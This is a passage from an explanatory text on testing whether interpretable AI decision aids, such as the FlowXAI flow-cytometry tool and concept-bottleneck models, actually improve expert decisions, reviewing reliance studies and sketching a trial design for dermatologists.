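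The grades are also more useful for some diagnoses than others. They were most useful for healthy samples, hairy cell leukaemia, and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and its close relatives. They were of limited use for mantle cell, follicular and lymphoplasmacytic lymphoma, which are hard to tell apart using the proteins measured. Thrun and colleagues advise leaving these mainly to expert review. A single success rate for all confident diagnoses would hide these differences, so a designer should show the rate for the particular diagnosis.

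A separate step looks for unusual samples before any diagnosis. Specialists examined 100 of the samples it flagged and found that 96 had technical or biological alterations that would make a diagnosis unreliable. But the software can't tell a badly prepared sample from a rare form of the disease. A laboratory that discarded flagged samples could miss the patients who most need a specialist. Thrun and colleagues say a person should review each flagged sample.

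The researchers also tested FlowXAI on 638 samples from a second centre, in Marburg, which used different antibodies to detect the proteins. When deciding whether a typical sample showed any lymphoma, FlowXAI was right for 99% of confident, 89% of probable and 69% of challenging cases. For each trial they retrained it on 200 of the Marburg samples, so the result shows that another laboratory can rebuild the tool with little data, but not that a finished version would work there unchanged.

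All of these samples came from past patients whose diagnoses were already known. Thrun and colleagues call for prospective testing, in which doctors would use the tool on new patients as they arrive. The study also did not test whether haematologists examine a sample more carefully when its grade is "challenging", or less carefully when it is "confident". Medical professionals can try FlowXAI on their own data at *PLAIT*, Philipps-University Marburg's public demonstration site, but the site states that it is not for use in diagnosis.

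## Testing whether experts decide better with the tool

An accurate tool such as FlowXAI does not necessarily lead to better decisions. A doctor may reject good advice, follow bad advice, or spend so long reading the display that she sees fewer patients. A team can find out whether the tool helps only by giving it to doctors and comparing their decisions with the ones they make without it.

### Four conditions

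A tool with built-in transparency offers the expert several things at once, and a good experiment adds them one at a time.

| Condition | What the expert gets | What comparing it with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | The case | – |
| Prediction only | The case and the tool's answer | Whether the answer helps |
| Visible structure | The same, with the findings, points or examples behind the answer | Whether seeing them helps |
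| Interaction | The same, with controls for changing them | Whether being able to correct them helps |

A team that only compares experts working unaided with experts who see both the prediction and the transparency features cannot tell whether an improvement came from the transparency or just from the prediction. The EEG study had no prediction-only condition, and Senoner and colleagues' study had no unaided condition. The retinopathy study included both.

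### Right and wrong cases

An aid can correct an expert when it is right and mislead her when it is wrong, so a single accuracy figure mixes two effects. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the expert's accuracy is R on those cases and W on the others, her overall accuracy is

aR + (1 − a)W.

Suppose that showing the findings raises doctors' accuracy when the tool is wrong (W) from 50% to 65%, because they catch more of its errors, but lowers their accuracy when it is right (R) from 95% to 93%, because they also reject more good advice. Overall accuracy then rises by 1.4 percentage points if the tool is right 80% of the time, but falls by about 1.2 points if it is right 95% of the time. Experiments usually include a higher proportion of errors than a tool would make in practice, so a hospital needs to know R and W separately to estimate the effect with its own tool.

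How often experts agree with the tool is also a poor substitute for testing whether they decide better with it. Suppose a tool answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the screen shows enough information to identify every error.

- Dr A accepts 80 answers, but chooses them at random. She accepts 64 right answers and correctly rejects 4 wrong ones, so she gets 68 questions right.
- Dr B also accepts 80 answers, but they are the right ones. She gets all 100 questions right.
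- Dr C accepts everything and gets 80 right.

Drs A and B rely on the tool equally often. Dr A cannot tell good advice from bad, while Dr C relies on the tool too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the losses from these two problems by comparing people's results with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. The distinction matters to a designer because telling Dr A to trust the tool less would not help her.

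When the answer is a number, researchers often measure weight of advice. If a doctor first estimates a risk at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and changes hers to 50%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the tool, a weight of 0.75. This measures how far the tool influenced her, but not whether her estimate became more accurate.

A trust questionnaire reveals little about whether experts decide better with the tool. A doctor who follows every answer and one who follows only the correct answers could both report that they trust it. High trust is desirable only where the tool is reliable, and its reliability varies from case to case.

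### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran all four conditions in two experiments with concept bottleneck models. In the first, 363 lay people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 lay people used the sparrow tool to tell two species apart. Each participant judged ten items, and the tool was right on eight of them. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

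| Condition | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three aided groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group that saw only the prediction did not. But when compared directly, the concept groups and the prediction-only group did not differ significantly, so the overall results don't establish that transparency helped.

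The bird results look less reassuring when divided by whether the tool was right.

| Condition | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 74% | About 69% |
| Prediction only | 85% | About 55% |
| Prediction and concepts | 90% | About 50% |
| Prediction and concepts that users could change | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures are calculated from rounded overall percentages and could be off by four or five points. In the last row, 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 60% gives the overall 83%. Participants in that row did better than people alone and slightly better than the tool alone, but still followed 40% of its wrong predictions. When the tool was wrong, all the aided groups seem to have done worse than unaided people. None of those differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each participant saw only two wrong predictions.

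With emails, seeing the concepts did seem to protect people from the tool's errors. When the tool was wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and people who could also change the concepts showed no significant advantage, so the result needs repeating.

### The people who never clicked

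About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird results, the interactive group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than the prediction-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). With emails, the interactive group had no significant advantage over the prediction-only group after the same exclusion.

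This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who click on the concepts may be more careful than people who don't, and would perhaps have done better in any condition. The prediction-only group had nothing to click on, so its less careful members stayed in the analysis. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the exclusion made little difference with emails. This only partly answers the concern, because being careful may matter more when people judge unfamiliar birds.

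They also attribute the rise from 83% to 86% mainly to better resistance to the tool's errors. People's accuracy did rise more when the tool was wrong (from 60% to 65%) than when it was right (from 89% to 91%). But the tool was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the cases where it was right contributed about 1.6 points to the overall rise and the others about 1.0. Compared with the prediction-only group, the people who clicked did significantly better only when the tool was right.

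The bird experiment was also unbalanced because the researchers excluded 196 people who failed attention checks, including 130 from the unaided group and 9 from the interactive group. They then assigned later recruits to whichever groups needed more people. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, who were assigned at random, but the attention checks still removed very different numbers of people from each group.

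Participants' use of the controls is more encouraging. With birds, they changed 33% of the concepts the tool had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Two researchers who labelled the items separately agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts, so participants may have had more trouble deciding what counted as a mistake in the emails. The researchers also chose bird photographs in which every relevant part was visible, and a clinic cannot select its patients in this way.

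Trust ratings would have been a misleading guide to how accurately people decided with the tool. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the aided groups in either experiment. In the bird experiment, the group that changed concepts was the most accurate, but its members were less inclined than the prediction-only group to agree that the tool could outperform a novice.

### Dermatologists with sliders

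Furby and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model with its intended users. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right on 70% of the images. Seven participants used the sliders to change at least one finding.

The doctors' diagnoses matched the model's original prediction on 65.6% of the images where they had changed a finding, and on 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing findings helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's true accuracy, because 65.6% is closer to that accuracy of 70%. But an agreement rate near the model's accuracy does not mean that people agreed with the right answers, as Dr A shows. In the bird experiment, the interactive group agreed with the tool about 79% of the time, almost exactly its accuracy, but still followed 40% of its errors.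 The doctors' lower agreement on images where they changed a finding may also reflect doubts they already had, since a doctor who doubts a prediction has more reason to move the sliders.

The study also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points after doctors changed findings. It counted a diagnosis as agreeing if it matched either the original prediction or one that appeared after a change, so agreement could not fall. Agreement with the final prediction was again 65.6%.

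Accuracy was nearly the same for doctors who changed findings (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%). The changes mostly improved the accuracy of the findings or left it about the same, but they generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the findings differently than the doctors did.

All 12 participants had the prediction, the findings and the sliders, and the two groups differed only in that one also had saliency maps. No dermatologists worked unaided, with the prediction alone, or with findings they could not change, so the study cannot show whether the prediction, the findings or the sliders helped. With 12 participants, it could have detected only a very large effect.

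In the second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with suggestions from a model. They were split into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model's accuracy and in what players could see. Players who saw the concepts but could not change them chose the best move more often than players who saw only the suggestion (91.0% versus 84.6% with the more accurate model, and 81.4% versus 78.1% with the less accurate one). Players who changed concepts did not do significantly better than the others.

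Where players changed a concept, their agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its original suggestion to 83.3% for its final one. The model may have persuaded them, or they may have moved the sliders until it agreed with them. Everyone played the first game unaided and the later ones with help, so any improvement includes the effect of practice.

### A clear model that hid its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which about 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. A linear model helped them by adding fixed amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Only some participants could see these amounts. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose almost all the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction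 and any difference in people's estimates came from the display.

People who saw the two-feature model's workings were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow it more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting their model's predictions.

The most important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the model's estimate than those who could not, even though the figure gave them the information they needed to notice the problem. The result was the same in the second experiment, where the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more familiar.

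In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew there was a model, and then revised their estimates with its help. Seeing the model's workings did not make its mistake harder to correct this time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment, and that estimating first had made them look at it. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the clear model again corrected less of the error when they saw no message, but the difference between the two displays was no longer significant among those who saw it.

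The message's effect supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the message also told people where to look. A real tool would need some way to detect unusual cases. The third experiment changed several things besides the order, including which earlier estimate people could see when giving their final one.

Confidence ratings were misleading here too. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the opaque eight-feature one, but their estimates followed both models equally closely.

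The participants were not experts, and seven familiar findings may distract a dermatologist less than a table of prices distracts a lay person. The experiments also show an advantage of transparency. The researchers could devise the apartment with three bathrooms because they could read the model and see where it would fail. Caruana's team found the asthma rule in the same way. Someone with time to inspect a model may find a mistake that a user working on a single case overlooks.

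### Later experiments

*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions people made with an opaque model and with interpretable ones, taking account of what they already believed. It found that interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than the available information justified. The degree of over-reliance varied between models that seemed equally readable.

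The layout may explain some of that variation. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model as either a score or a set of rules. The two versions always gave the same answers, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole numbers with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. The simplicity that makes a scoring card easy to use may also lead people to rely on it too much.

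Transparency can also make experts' decisions worse. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. When the employees felt very uncertain, they accepted fewer recommendations from an interpretable model than from an opaque one that performed similarly, and their decisions were worse. Interviews suggested that they overestimated how well they understood the interpretable model and overruled it for reasons that seemed sound. They may have accepted the opaque model because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. This is one of the few experiments with people doing their normal jobs, and it suggests that even experts can use a transparent tool badly.

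Two other experiments help explain why a display that seems clear can mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood a chart of feature importance better than a full description of the model, but they were also more likely to draw conclusions the chart did not support. Casolin (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found that explanations containing examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice. This risk may also apply to prototype networks, which explain their predictions with examples.

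Some studies found that transparency helped or made little difference. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, in which an AI suggested routes through mazes. People followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, for example by highlighting where the route crossed a wall. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicting the demand for bicycles were about equally accurate whether or not they could see how the model worked.

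These results may differ because some answers are easier for users to check than others. Anyone can see that a route through the maze crosses a wall. A user can also see the $350,000 the model assigns to a bathroom, but has to work out why that figure is wrong for this apartment. A lesion tool that puts "veil" next to the blue area it responded to would be closer to the maze, at least for a doctor who can recognise that the blue is ink.

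### A plan for twelve dermatologists

Suppose a team has built the seven-finding lesion tool and can recruit 12 dermatologists who did not help build it. The team collects 168 photographs of lesions with known biopsy results and divides them into four sets of 42, each with a similar mix of diagnoses and difficulty. In each set, the tool is right on 28 lesions and wrong on 14.

| Dermatologists | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
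|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No aid | Prediction | Findings | Findings with controls |
| 4 to 6 | Prediction | Findings | Findings with controls | No aid |
| 7 to 9 | Findings | Findings with controls | No aid | Prediction |
| 10 to 12 | Findings with controls | No aid | Prediction | Findings |

Every dermatologist works in every condition, and three dermatologists see each lesion in each condition. No one sees the same lesion twice. The team can therefore compare the conditions using the same lesions and the same doctors. If different doctors worked in each condition, one unusually good doctor in a small group could make a condition look better than it is.

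The order of the conditions matters because a dermatologist might learn from the tool and carry that knowledge into her unaided cases. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had used the clear two-feature model began to make estimates like the model's before they saw its prediction. The dermatologist can assess half of her unaided lesions before she first sees the tool and half at the end, with the other conditions in a different order for each member of her group. A difference between the two halves would show the effect of learning or fatigue.

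The errors should come from the tool's real mistakes on new patients, because invented ones may be too easy or too hard to spot. The team should include several kinds:

| Planted case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A wrong finding causes a wrong answer, such as ink that the tool takes for a veil | Whether doctors notice the finding and correct it |
| The findings are right but the answer is wrong | Whether doctors remember that the checklist has limits |
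| The lesion is of a type missing from the training data, and the answer is wrong | Whether doctors notice that the case is unusual |
| A finding is wrong but the answer is right | Whether a visible slip makes doctors reject good advice |

The last kind belongs among the 28 lesions that the tool gets right. Bogani and colleagues found weak evidence that such errors made people reject correct predictions when they could see the concepts but not change them.

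The number of wrong predictions limits what the test can detect. Suppose doctors who see only the prediction reject 50% of the tool's errors, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of readings required in each condition:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 166.

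Twelve doctors who each see 14 wrong predictions provide 168 readings. If each saw only six, they would provide 72, and the test could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 72%. Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people in each condition, each seeing two wrong predictions, which gives 170 readings per condition. The formula assumes that readings are independent, but readings by the same doctor tend to be alike, as do readings of the same lesion. The team should therefore simulate its own design before recruiting anyone. If it cannot get enough readings, it is better to leave the controls for a later study than to include fewer wrong predictions.

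Before the test, the team has to define a good decision. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call a decision flawed unless they have specified the best decision and given participants enough information to reach it. For the lesion tool, the team could say that a missed melanoma counts as much as ten unnecessary biopsies. It should also tell the dermatologists that the tool will make errors more often in the test than in practice. Otherwise, a doctor who relies on the tool's published accuracy would do badly for a reason unrelated to the display.

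The main results are the doctors' accuracy when the tool is right and their accuracy when it is wrong, each with its margin of error. The team should count missed melanomas separately and record the time spent on each lesion, including any time spent changing findings. At 40 seconds per lesion, the whole test would take each doctor just under two hours. Doctors can spread it over several sessions, which also limits fatigue.

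The results for the condition with the controls include every doctor assigned to it, even those who never use the controls, because some doctors in a clinic won't use them either. To learn whether checking a finding helps, the team can have the software prompt doctors to check the findings for a random half of the lesions. Comparing the two halves would not depend on which doctors tend to check findings on their own.

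The team might also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer. This shows how often doctors switch from a wrong diagnosis to a right one after seeing the answer, and how often they do the reverse. But recording a diagnosis first may also make doctors more careful, as it seems to have done with the apartments, so the test should include this step only if the finished tool will too.

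### Following the tool into the clinic

Doctors who know they are in a test full of errors will probably be more alert than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how many errors they would catch at work. The tool can first run in the clinic without showing doctors its answers, which lets the team measure its accuracy on current patients without affecting their care. Clinics can then start using it at different times, in random order, so the team can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that don't yet have it.

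The software should record the original prediction and findings, every change, the time taken and the doctor's decision. In Furby and colleagues' expert study, doctors changed fewer findings as they went on. In a clinic, a similar decline could mean that doctors have learned when to check, or that they have stopped checking. The team can tell which by checking whether the doctors still correct wrong findings.

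Outcomes are harder to collect. A biopsy shows whether a doctor was right to refer a lesion, but most patients she doesn't refer never have a biopsy, so missed melanomas can go undetected for months. The team should arrange for a random sample of these patients to return for another examination.

The tool's errors will also be rare. If it is right 95% of the time, a clinic that sees 1,000 lesions a year will get about 50 wrong predictions a year, and would need more than three years to collect the 166 that the test required for one condition. Several clinics can pool their cases to reach that number sooner. Meanwhile, doctors can review a few archived lesions every few months, some with the tool and some without, to check whether they still catch its mistakes and can still diagnose lesions without it.
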